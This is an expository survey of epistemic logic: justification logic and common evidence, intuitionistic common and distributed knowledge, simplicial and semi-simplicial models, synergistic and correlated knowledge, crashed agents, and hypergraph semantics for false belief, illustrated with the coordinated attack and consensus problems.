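Justification logic represents both what a person knows and how she came to know it. Instead of "Ann knows φ", it has formulas of the form [t]φ, which mean that t is evidence for φ. The term t can stand for a signed letter or for a whole proof, and its structure shows how Ann built the evidence from simpler pieces. Artemov developed the first such logic, the Logic of Proofs, in the 1990s. Most of its axioms correspond to familiar axioms about knowledge.

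| Name | Axiom | Counterpart for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Application | [t](φ → ψ) → ([s]φ → [t·s]ψ) | Closure |
| Inspection | [t]φ → [!t][t]φ | Positive introspection |
| Reflexivity | [t]φ → φ | Truth |
| Sum | [t]φ → [t+s]φ, and [s]φ → [t+s]φ | None |

Suppose Ann's timetable t shows that if today is Sunday, the train leaves at noon, and her calendar s shows that today is Sunday. Then t·s is her evidence that the train leaves at noon. The term !t stands for her check that the timetable supports the claim about Sundays, and t+s stands for the two documents filed together. Constants stand for evidence for the axioms, and we can leave some out to describe people who don't know every axiom. A long chain of reasoning requires a long term, so we can distinguish what Ann has worked out from what merely follows from her evidence.

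### Evidence for common knowledge

*Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer, 2010) extends this logic to groups. In it, [t]ᵢφ means that t is agent i's evidence for φ, [t]_E φ that t is everyone's evidence for φ, and [t]_C φ that t is common evidence for φ. We can think of a proof that φ is common knowledge as an infinite list of proofs, one for each level Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on. Nobody can write out such a list, so the logic needs a finite term that generates it.

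| Operation | What we start with | What we get |
|---|---|---|
| Tupling | Evidence t₁, …, tₙ for φ, one term for each agent | ⟨t₁, …, tₙ⟩, everyone's evidence for φ |
| Projection | Everyone's evidence t for φ | πᵢt, agent i's evidence for φ |
| Head of the list | Common evidence t for φ | ccl₁(t), everyone's evidence for φ |
| Tail of the list | Common evidence t for φ | ccl₂(t), everyone's evidence that t is common evidence for φ |
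| Induction | φ is true, and t is common evidence for φ → [s]_E φ | ind(t,s), common evidence for φ |

The head and tail operations correspond to the fixed-point axiom. The induction operation lets us construct common evidence for an event such as a phone call. Let φ be "Ann and Bob are on the phone and she has just told him the plan", and let s be what they hear. Suppose the logic, with suitable axioms about phone calls, proves φ → [s]_E φ. If there is a common constant for every axiom, we can combine these constants into common evidence t for this theorem. Then ind(t,s) is common evidence for φ whenever the call takes place, and taking the tail repeatedly gives evidence for any finite level.

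Induction yields common evidence only if t is already common evidence. In this example, t comes from axioms that both people accept and that each knows the other accepts. These axioms play much the same role as the shared standards of reasoning in Lewis's account.

Artemov's earlier notion, justified common knowledge (2006), has no such induction. It formalizes McCarthy's idea of what "any fool" knows. The usual definition takes the weakest solution of the equation X = E(φ ∧ X), whereas Artemov accepts any solution. Every solution entails the weakest one, so justified common knowledge implies ordinary common knowledge, but the converse can fail. For example, suppose the members of a club have read its handbook together and have just watched a match together. If only the handbook counts as common evidence, its rules are justified common knowledge, but the score of the match is only ordinary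 common knowledge. In the models for Artemov's logic, common evidence has its own accessibility relation, which the individuals' relations do not fully determine.

### Completeness and realization

Bucheli and colleagues add an evidence function to possible-worlds models, which lists the sentences that each term supports at each world. Agent i has evidence t for φ if t supports φ and φ is true at every world accessible to i. For common evidence, φ must be true at every reachable world. The evidence function resembles the list of sentences in an awareness model, except that it must respect the operations on terms. For example, if t supports φ → ψ and s supports φ, then t·s must support ψ.

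They prove that their axioms are complete for these models, and even for models with a single world. They also prove that adding terms for common knowledge yields no new theorems about individual evidence.

The completeness proof involves a world where every finite level of "everyone knows p" has evidence and p is true at every reachable world, but no term is common evidence for p. The corresponding case cannot arise in ordinary possible-worlds models, where the finite levels together imply common knowledge. With explicit evidence, each level can have its own reason without any single finite reason covering them all.

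If we replace every term in a theorem of this logic with the matching operator K, E or C, we get a theorem about ordinary common knowledge. Realization is the reverse, where we take any theorem about ordinary common knowledge and replace its operators with terms to get a theorem about evidence. Artemov proved that this is possible for a single agent with positive introspection. Whether it is possible for common knowledge was an open question in 2010.

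Bucheli and colleagues explain why the usual methods fail. One method extracts terms from a proof in a suitable system, but some of these systems derive Cφ from infinitely many premises Eφ, E²φ, E³φ, …. The evidence for one premise may have nothing in common with the evidence for the next, so it is hard to find a finite term that covers them all. There is also a system with only finitely many premises, but its unusual structure makes it hard to extract terms from its proofs. Another method uses the model from the completeness proof, but its worlds lack the properties the method requires. A theorem that could not be realized would be a principle about common knowledge that these operations on evidence cannot justify.

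### Coordinated attack with evidence

Gray's two generals never attack, because messages that might not arrive cannot create common knowledge. Bucheli and colleagues restate the argument in terms of evidence. Let d be "General A's message has arrived". If General B trusts the signature, the message m₁ is his evidence for d, written [m₁]_B d. When his acknowledgement m₂ reaches A, it is A's evidence that B has this evidence, written [m₂]_A [m₁]_B d.

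Assume that the generals have common evidence t that they attack only if s is evidence for both generals that they are attacking. Assume also that they have common evidence r that they attack only if the first message has arrived.

1. The first assumption is [t]_C(a → [s]_E a). By induction, a → [ind(t,s)]_C a.
2. The second assumption is [r]_C(a → d). By application, a → [r·ind(t,s)]_C d.

So they attack only if they have common evidence that the message arrived. They can lack it for two reasons.

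The first is the usual one. Take worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3, where d (the message has arrived) is true in all but world 3. At world 0, B considers world 1 possible. At world 1, A considers world 2 possible, and at world 2, B considers world 3 possible. At world 0, both messages have arrived and each general has the evidence described above, but the chain leads to world 3, where d is false.

The second is that evidence may be missing even when nobody has any doubts. In an ordinary possible-worlds model with only one world, every truth is common knowledge. But if both messages have arrived in a one-world model where the generals' only evidence, apart from evidence for the axioms, is m₁, m₂ and whatever the operations build from them, then no term is common evidence for d. If some term had to be, we could erase the terms and conclude that d is common knowledge whenever B knows d and A knows that B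 knows it, which is false. The same argument applies to any finite number of messages.

Evidence can also be missing at an earlier step. If B forgot to sign the acknowledgement, A might receive it and still not accept it as evidence that B got the message. The generals stay in camp in all these cases, but the remedies differ, because a more reliable messenger doesn't help if the acknowledgement is unsigned.

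### When truth requires proof

In justification logic, a sentence can be true without anyone having evidence for it. Intuitionistic logic instead ties truth to proof, so it rejects the law of excluded middle, according to which φ ∨ ¬φ is always true. Its models consist of stages of information ordered from earlier to later, and whatever is true at one stage remains true at all later ones. Zenger (2025), in *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic*, gives the example of the unsolved question whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. At the present stage, neither P = NP nor its negation is true. But "if P = NP, then NP = coNP" is already true, because any later stage that contains a proof of P = NP will also contain a proof of NP = coNP.

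Jäger and Marti added knowledge and common knowledge to this logic. Each agent has an accessibility relation, and any world accessible from a later stage must also be accessible from every earlier one, so nobody loses knowledge as information grows. In *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*, Zenger (2026) interprets the agents as mathematicians. A stage contains every theorem proved so far, but Ann knows only those whose proofs she has found or read. If Bob proves something new without telling her, the stage changes and she keeps the knowledge she had.

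The definition of common knowledge hardly changes. Cφ is true when φ is true at the present stage and at every world reachable through the agents' relations, so Cφ is the weakest solution of X = φ ∧ E(X).

If Ann's relation is an equivalence relation, however, she can never learn anything from a new proof. Suppose that v is a later stage than w. Since v is accessible from itself, Jäger and Marti's condition makes it accessible from w, so the two stages are in the same cell of her partition and she knows exactly the same things at both. Zenger calls such mathematicians "hyper-skeptical" because they distrust every theorem proved after the first stage.

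With partitions, knowledge obeys classical logic although mathematics does not. Kφ ∨ ¬Kφ and Cφ ∨ ¬Cφ are always true, while φ ∨ ¬φ need not be. The logic also loses the disjunction property, by which a disjunction is valid only if one of its parts is. To prove this property for weaker relations, we take a model where the first part is false at some stage and another where the second part is, and add a new stage that precedes both. Neither part is true at the new stage, so the disjunction is not valid. This proof fails with partitions because the new stage would join the agents' cells and could change what they know at the later stages. Although partitions describe ideally self-aware agents in classical epistemic logic, reflexive and transitive relations describe better reasoners here.

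Marti had found complete axioms for arbitrary and for reflexive relations. Zenger adds complete axioms for relations that are reflexive and transitive, and for partitions. Every sentence that is false in some model of one of these kinds is also false in a finite model of the same kind, and an algorithm can decide validity in exponential time. For partitions, Zenger translates classical common knowledge into the intuitionistic logic and concludes that deciding validity is EXPTIME-complete, as in the classical case, so no essentially faster method exists. Zenger also gives proof systems without an induction rule, in which a proof may loop back to an earlier step, which makes the search for proofs easier to automate. The 2025 thesis notes that its arguments use classical logic, so an intuitionist might not accept all of them.

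### Pooling proofs

Jäger and Marti also introduced intuitionistic distributed knowledge, but only for the group of all agents. Murai and Sano, in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic with Distributed Knowledge*, extend it to every group. They keep the standard definition, which uses the intersection of the agents' relations. This works because the intersection satisfies Jäger and Marti's condition if each relation does, so distributed knowledge also persists. Murai and Sano's axioms include group monotonicity, and they prove the axioms complete and the logic decidable.

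In classical logic, φ is compatible with what a group knows exactly when the group does not know ¬φ. Intuitionistic logic does not allow this definition, so "compatible" needs its own operator. This operator is hard to define because learning usually rules out possibilities, whereas a true sentence of intuitionistic logic must stay true. Suppose a group leaves p open at an early stage and learns at the next, final stage that p is false. Balbiani (2025), in *Intuitionistic modal logics*, compares three definitions that disagree about whether p is compatible with what the group knows at the early stage.

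| Originator | φ is compatible with the group's knowledge if the group leaves open a world where φ is true | Is p compatible at the early stage? | At the later stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer Servi | at the present stage | Yes | No |
| Wijesekera | at the present stage and every later one | No | No |
| Přenosil | at the present stage or some earlier one | Yes | Yes |

Fischer Servi's definition gives an answer that doesn't persist, so it requires a restriction on models that excludes this example. In the restricted models all three definitions agree. Balbiani uses Přenosil's definition, which needs no restriction. Its drawback is that p still counts as compatible with the group's knowledge at the later stage, when the group knows that p is false, so "compatible" means something closer to "was once left open".

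Balbiani states group monotonicity twice, once for each operator, because neither operator can be defined from the other. If either of two groups knows φ, the combined group knows it too, and if φ is compatible with the combined group's knowledge, it is compatible with each group's knowledge. Balbiani also drops Jäger and Marti's condition and makes knowledge persist by definition, so that a group knows φ if φ is true at every world the group leaves open now or at any later stage.

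Balbiani proves that no sentence of this language can distinguish models where the groups' relations are partitions from models where they are only reflexive and symmetric, so positive introspection is not valid even for partitions. A group may know φ but consider possible a world where it could later consider possible a world in which φ is false. The group's knowledge of φ persists in its own future but not in every future it considers possible.

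### Finding access to a proof

Artemov and Protopopescu connect knowledge more closely with proof. They take knowing φ to mean having verified that φ has a proof, perhaps without seeing one. They accept φ → Kφ because a proof is itself a verification. They reject Kφ → φ and accept only Kφ → ¬¬φ, which means that nobody can refute what someone has verified.

If every agent satisfies φ → Kφ, common knowledge is equivalent to "everyone knows". Applying the principle to the sentence Eφ gives Eφ → EEφ, and repeating this step gives every further level. The principle also makes every truth common knowledge. This may suit an ideal community where everybody can inspect every proof, but it makes common knowledge useless for describing what people have yet to tell each other.

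*Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (Lewitzka 2020) avoids this by distinguishing proofs that someone has carried out from proofs that are merely possible. An agent knows φ if she has found access to a proof of φ, for example by understanding it. A proof of "i knows φ" is a pair (s,t), where t is a proof of φ and s is i's access to it. Everyone has access to the actual proofs without effort, but a possible proof may take work to find, so φ → Kφ fails. Kφ → φ holds because the pair contains a proof of φ.

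For common knowledge, everyone in the group must have the same access s to the proof. This access must also be self-referential, meaning that if s gives one member access to some proof, s gives every member access to that fact. In Lewitzka's example, a lecturer proves a theorem on the blackboard, and the students see both the proof and each other following it. The lecture is their common access, and together with the proof it forms a finite proof that the theorem is common knowledge. Like Harman's shared situations and Lewis's states of affairs, it supports all the levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" at once.

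An intuitionistic proof of a disjunction shows which part is true. So if a group has common knowledge of "φ or ψ" in this sense, it has common knowledge of φ or common knowledge of ψ. In a possible-worlds model, people can have common knowledge that a covered coin shows heads or tails without anyone knowing which. Lewitzka treats φ ∨ ¬φ as a classical truth but does not assume that agents know it, since an agent who knew it for every φ would know whether each φ is true.

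Lewitzka also considers common knowledge as merely the conjunction of all finite levels of knowledge. Suppose the generals' messenger takes an hour for the first journey and doubles his speed for each subsequent one. After two hours he has made infinitely many deliveries, and the generals have every finite level. But they may not know the infinite conjunction as a single proposition, so their common knowledge may lack positive introspection. Lewitzka says they can now attack, but this is doubtful if they lack such introspection, since Ann and Bob also have every finite level at the limit state and never act.

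To model these ideas, Lewitzka uses a Heyting algebra, a lattice of propositions ordered by entailment in which the top element stands for whatever someone has actually proved. Writing K, E and C for operations on propositions, the conditions include

C(m) ≤ Kᵢ(m) and C(m) ≤ C(Kᵢ(m)), for every member i.

Together they imply C(m) ≤ E(E(m)). So common knowledge can coincide with "everyone knows" only if E(m) ≤ E(E(m)) for every proposition m. Artemov and Protopopescu's principle guarantees this inequality. A single counterexample is enough to keep the two distinct, such as a theorem that every student has worked out alone without knowing that the others have too.

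The conditions also allow the opposite extreme, where nothing is common knowledge except what someone has proved. They do not require C to be the weakest suitable operation, and neither does Artemov's justified common knowledge. Lewitzka could not express the infinite conjunction with an axiom, so Lewitzka instead singles out the intended models, where C has the right meaning.

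## Knowledge as a local state: groups that know more than their members' pool

Computer scientists use the term *local state* for everything an agent has observed and stored, such as the messages one of Gray's generals received. We usually start with worlds and use the agents' local states to divide them into cells, but we can also start with local states and build worlds from them.

*Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (van Ditmarsch, Goubault and colleagues, 2020) surveys models of this kind, called simplicial models. A point, or *vertex*, stands for one agent's local state. Local states that can occur together form a *simplex*, which is an edge for two agents, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A *facet*, which is a simplex that is not part of a larger one, stands for a state of the whole system. If two facets share Ann's vertex, she is in the same local state in both and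 cannot tell them apart.

The nine-state example has two agents with three cells each, which gives six vertices. They form a path, in which the agents alternate:

{1,2,3} – {1,2,3,4} – {4,5,6} – {5,6,7,8} – {7,8,9} – {9}.

Each edge stands for the states its two ends share. The first edge stands for states 1, 2 and 3, the next for state 4, and the last for state 9. At state 1, it is not common knowledge that the state is not 9, because the chain linking state 1 to state 9 runs along the whole path.

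### Group knowledge as shared vertices

The definitions of knowledge now depend on which vertices two facets share.

- An agent knows φ at a facet if φ is true at every facet that contains her vertex.
- A group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true at every facet that contains all the members' vertices.
- A group has common knowledge of φ if φ is true at every facet that a chain can reach, where each facet in the chain shares at least one member's vertex with the next.

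Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each receive a 0 or a 1 and see only their own number. Each has two possible local states, so there are six vertices. There are eight triangles, one for each combination of numbers, and they form an octahedron. Whichever triangle is actual, the definitions require φ to be true at the following triangles.

| Type of knowledge | Triangles where φ must be true | How many |
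|---|---|---|
| Ann's knowledge | Those with her vertex | 4 |
| Ann and Bob's distributed knowledge | Those with the edge between their vertices | 2 |
| Distributed knowledge of all three | Those with all three vertices | 1 |
| Ann and Bob's common knowledge | Those that a chain through Ann's and Bob's vertices can reach | 8 |

All the agents together have distributed knowledge of everything true at the actual facet, because no other facet has the same vertices. Distributed knowledge is therefore trivial for the whole group, but not for smaller groups. Ann and Bob, for example, cannot work out Carol's number.

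We can also require neighbouring triangles in a chain to share an edge. This gives a form of common distributed knowledge in which the groups are all the pairs of agents. Such chains still reach every triangle on the octahedron. In the muddy children puzzle with three children, a chain never leaves its first triangle, because any two children can together see all three foreheads, so no two triangles share an edge.

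### Which possible-worlds models these are

Simplicial models correspond exactly to possible-worlds models that meet three conditions:

- Every agent has a partition.
- The model is *proper*, so for any two worlds, at least one agent can tell them apart.
- The model is *local*, so for each basic fact, there is an agent who always knows whether it is true.

To translate such a model into a simplicial model, we turn each cell of each agent's partition into a vertex, and each world into the facet formed by the cells that contain it. Translating back gives the original model, and the same sentences are true in both models. Common and distributed knowledge in simplicial models are therefore the standard notions, and simplicial models are a new way to describe some familiar models.

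The nine-state example is not proper, because neither agent can tell state 1 from state 2. The path merges these states, so it cannot represent the event that the state is odd. The locality requirement is easier to meet. In the box of coins, neither Ann nor Bob knows whether the coins match, so "the coins match" is not local. We can replace it with two local facts, one about Ann's penny and one about Bob's quarter. A similar replacement is possible in every finite proper model, although the new facts may let the agents express things they could not express before.

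The geometric description is useful because it allows results from topology to be applied. When agents exchange messages, their complex changes shape in regular ways. For instance, a triangle may divide into smaller ones, or a hole may open. According to *Knowledge and simplicial complexes*, the features that survive these changes determine which tasks the agents can carry out.

### Two edges between the same vertices

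In a simplicial complex, two vertices have at most one edge between them, while a *semi-simplicial set* allows several. *Synergistic Knowledge* (Cachin, Lehnherr and Studer, 2024) gives the example of two computer processes, P and Q, that each add a value to a shared queue at the same time. Each process knows that its own value is in the queue but not whose value is first. There are two possible worlds, one for each order, and each process has the same local state in both. The two local states can be drawn as vertices, and the two worlds as edges between them. P and Q could not work out the order by pooling their local states, but the queue contains it.

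*Semi-simplicial Set Models for Distributed Knowledge* (Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with triangles. Three sensors, a, b and c, watch overlapping areas, and each has counted exactly one target in its own area. Any two sensors can jointly establish whether they are seeing the same target, but neither can do so alone. There are five possibilities for which sensors are seeing the same target.

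| World | Number of targets | a and b | a and c | b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same | same | same |
| 2 | 2 | same | different | different |
| 3 | 2 | different | same | different |
| 4 | 2 | different | different | same |
| 5 | 3 | different | different | different |

Each sensor's local state is a count of one in every world, so all five triangles have the same three vertices. But two edges connect each pair of vertices, one for "same target" and one for "different targets".

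Sensor a cannot tell worlds 1 and 4 apart, and neither can sensor b. Both sensors' relations connect the two worlds, so the intersection of the relations does too. On the standard definition, a and b therefore cannot distinguish the worlds by pooling what they know. But the two worlds' triangles have different edges between a and b, so the sensors can distinguish the worlds as a pair. In world 1 the pair knows that there are at most two targets, because its edge also belongs to world 2 but to no other world. All three sensors together can identify the world.

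To represent this, Goubault and colleagues give every group its own relation, and a group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true at every world accessible through that relation. They require only that if a group can't tell two worlds apart, no subgroup can either. This guarantees group monotonicity, but the group's relation may be smaller than the intersection of its members' relations.

### Why the axioms stay the same

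Surprisingly, this change produces no new logic. Goubault and colleagues prove that for every model of this kind there is another in which each group's relation is exactly the intersection and the same sentences about distributed knowledge are true. Each world in the new model is a history, a sequence of steps between worlds of the old one. Each step is labelled with a largest possible group that cannot tell apart the two worlds the step connects.

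For example, each sensor alone would confuse world 1 with world 5, but any two together would tell them apart. There are therefore three steps from world 1 to world 5, one for each sensor, each leading to its own copy of world 5. Sensor a cannot rule out one copy and sensor b cannot rule out another, so the intersection of their relations excludes both. The disadvantage is that the new model has infinitely many worlds.

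The queue can be modelled with four worlds, the same four as the box of coins, if "P's value is first" corresponds to "the coins match". In both cases, neither agent alone knows whether the statement is true, but the pair does. Every sentence about individual, common or distributed knowledge has the same truth value in both cases. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* makes the same comparison in abstract form.

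The usual axioms therefore do not determine where a group's information comes from. Ann and Bob have each seen one of the coins, so all their information is in their own minds. P and Q have seen nothing that reveals the order, and that information is in something they share.

### Synergistic knowledge

Cachin and colleagues distinguish these sources in the logical language. They replace the group with an *agent pattern*, a set of groups that each contribute what their members can establish jointly. In the pattern [a,b], a and b contribute separately, while in [ab] they contribute as a pair. [a,b]φ is true if φ holds in every world where the vertices of a and b are the same as in the actual world, which is ordinary distributed knowledge. [ab]φ is true if φ holds in every world where the edge between them is the same. For the three sensors, [ab,ac,bc] identifies the world, because no two rows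 of the table agree in all of the last three columns.

Most of the axioms are those of distributed knowledge with patterns in place of groups. The new one concerns a group B that is part of a group already in the pattern G:

[G ∪ {B}]φ → [G]φ.

Including B in the pattern adds no knowledge. For example, an edge already determines its two ends, so [ab,a]φ implies [ab]φ. By monotonicity, [a]φ implies [ab,a]φ, so a pair knows whatever either member knows. The converse is not valid, and [ab]φ does not even imply [a,b]φ. Cachin and colleagues prove that their axioms are complete.

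In the consensus problem, each of several processes must decide on a value after finitely many steps. They must all decide on the same value, and one of them must have proposed it. Maurice Herlihy defined the *consensus number* of a shared object as the largest number of processes that can solve this problem using finitely many copies of the object and any number of ordinary memory registers. Every protocol for the problem has a critical state, in which the next process to move determines the outcome. The processes must then be able to find out which of them moved first.

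For three processes, Cachin and colleagues use three distinct triangles with the same vertices and edges, one for each possible first mover. The processes cannot find out who moved first with the pattern [ab,ac,bc], but they can with [abc]. The patterns stand for access to shared objects, so this matches the fact that three processes need an object with a consensus number of at least 3. The model expresses that fact but does not explain it, because its designers chose the triangles to fit it.

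Their other example is the dining cryptographers problem. Three cryptographers want to know whether their employer or one of them paid for dinner, without exposing the payer if it was one of them. Each pair shares a coin that only those two can see. The model leaves out most of the protocol and has eight worlds, one for each way the coins can land. The employer paid if the number of tails is even. No two coins are enough to determine whether the employer paid, so the cryptographers need all three pairs.

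### Correlated knowledge

Baltag and Smets (2010), in *Correlated Knowledge*, had already proposed group relations smaller than the intersection, for use in quantum physics. They treat each part of a physical system as an agent that "knows" whatever observations of that part could reveal. Distributed knowledge is what separate observations of the parts could reveal when pooled. Correlated knowledge also includes what joint observations of several parts could reveal. Baltag and Smets argue that distributed knowledge is adequate for classical physics, but that an entangled quantum system carries more information than its parts do separately.

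Superdense coding is an example. Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. To send Bob two ordinary bits, Alice transforms her qubit in one of four ways and sends it to him. He then recovers the bits by measuring both qubits together. If we treat the qubits as the agents, there are four worlds, and no measurement of one qubit alone can tell them apart. A joint measurement reveals both bits, but measuring each qubit separately and comparing the results would reveal at most one. As a semi-simplicial set, this model has two vertices joined by four edges, one for each world.

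*Automated Proof Search System For Logic Of Correlated Knowledge* (Giedra and Alonderis, 2019) restates the formal definition and shows that an algorithm can decide which sentences are valid. A state assigns a result to every joint observation by all the agents. To find the results for a smaller group, we combine the results over everything the other agents might observe. A group can't tell two states apart if all its joint observations have the same results in both.

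Suppose the results are probabilities, which we combine by addition, and Ann and Bob are looking at two coins made by the same machine.

| What Ann and Bob see | Machine s | Machine t |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/2 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, heads | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, tails | 1/2 | 0 |

Ann sees heads with probability 1/2 whether the machine is s or t, and so does Bob. So neither can tell the machines apart, and telling each other these probabilities does not help. But if they observe the coins jointly, they find that the coins always match with machine s and never match with machine t.

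The axioms include group monotonicity and the S5 axioms for every group. The whole system knows everything that is true, as in simplicial models. Further axioms ensure that each joint observation has exactly one result and that the group knows it.

The computer security paper *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) defines a similar form of group knowledge, which includes all of the group's distributed knowledge and can include more.

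### Whose knowledge is it?

Under these stronger notions, a group knows whatever any member knows and never loses knowledge when someone joins. They also agree with the standard definition whenever the group's relation is the intersection of its members' relations. But the members cannot always learn what the group knows by sharing what they know. To learn it, P and Q must look at the queue, and in the qubit example someone must bring the qubits together. Crescenzi's groups also know more than the intersection allows, but only because members draw conclusions from each other's reports.

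It therefore seems more accurate to attribute the extra knowledge to another source. We can always add an agent who represents what a and b can establish jointly. The pair's knowledge is then the ordinary distributed knowledge of a, b and the new agent. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* points out that if we do this for every group, n agents become 2ⁿ − 1, and each group's distributed knowledge becomes some agent's individual knowledge.

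However, whether a group needs a further source often depends on how much we include in the local states. If Ann and Bob write down each result in order, they can compare their notebooks and find the correlation by ordinary pooling. The sensors could do the same if they recorded where their targets were. In these cases the joint source only stands in for details that the model leaves out. The qubits are different, because before the measurement there is no further detail about either one alone that we could add to its local state.

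In *Reasoning about Quantum Knowledge*, D'Hondt and Panangaden question whether we should attribute knowledge to qubits. They discuss an earlier proposal that an agent knows everything that measurements of her own qubits could in principle show. They object that this ignores correlations between agents, and that an agent can't read off a qubit's state because measuring it changes it. On their account, an agent's knowledge depends on her stored classical information, such as measurement results and messages, and on her part in the protocol. So when Bob has both qubits but has not yet measured them, he does not know Alice's bits, although the information is at his location.

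Correlated knowledge is thus better understood as what a group could find out with the means it shares. This concept is useful for deciding whether a system can perform a task, but it is further than ordinary distributed knowledge from what anyone knows.

### Agents that crash

Computer processes sometimes crash. We can represent this with facets of different sizes. If one of three processes has crashed, the state of the system is an edge between the other two, and the crashed process has no vertex there.

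Goubault and colleagues call an agent dead if it considers no world possible, not even the actual one. By the usual definition, a dead agent knows every sentence, including contradictions, and any group with a dead member has distributed knowledge of every sentence too. Group monotonicity still holds, but a group can gain "knowledge" just because a dead agent joins it. What a group knows is guaranteed to be true only if all its members are alive. Other logicians avoid this by using a third truth value, so that sentences about what a dead agent knows can be undefined.

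If the surviving processes can always detect crashes, they have distributed knowledge of which processes have crashed, but if they never can, no group can rule out that every process outside it has crashed. Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses used common knowledge to determine how many rounds of messages processes need to reach agreement simultaneously when some of them may crash.

### False beliefs

In a simplicial model, an agent's own vertex always belongs to the actual facet, so she always considers the actual state possible and can never believe anything false. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* allows false beliefs by adding a *belief function*, which maps each of an agent's vertices to the vertex she believes she is at. She believes whatever is true at every facet that contains the believed vertex. Applying the function twice must give the same result as applying it once, which gives her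 positive and negative introspection. Agents can then be wrong about their own local states, unless we add a condition that rules this out.

For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have the number 1, and the only other possible states are those in which exactly one of them has 0. If the belief functions map each person's 1 to 0, each is certain that he or she alone has 0. All three are wrong, and any two of their beliefs contradict each other.

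Another approach allows an agent to have several vertices in the same simplex, but it is unclear what being in several local states at once would mean. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) instead extends David Lehnherr's work on directed simplicial complexes. It represents each state of the system by a *directed hyperedge*, which divides the agents' local states into a *tail* and a *head*. An agent considers a state possible if her present local state is in its tail. If her local state is in the head of the actual state, she wrongly rules that state out.

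Suppose a train is either running or cancelled. Bob always knows which, but Ann always believes it is running. Ann's local state is the same in both cases, while Bob's is different in each.

| State of the system | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|
| The train is running | Ann's state, Bob's "running" state | none |
| The train is cancelled | Bob's "cancelled" state | Ann's state |

If the train is cancelled, Ann considers only "running" possible. Her local state is the same in every state she considers possible, so her beliefs are also the same, and she has both positive and negative introspection. Her beliefs are consistent as long as her local state is in at least one tail. She knows only what is true in every state compatible with her local state, including states she does not consider possible. So even when the train is running, her belief that it is running is true but not knowledge.

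*Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* has operators only for individual knowledge and belief, but we can add the standard group notions. Common belief is easy to define by following chains of states that the agents consider possible. When the train is cancelled, Ann believes that it is common belief between her and Bob that it is running, although Bob does not believe this. Distributed belief is less satisfactory. No state has both Ann's local state and Bob's "cancelled" state in its tail, so on the intersection definition, Ann and Bob together believe everything.
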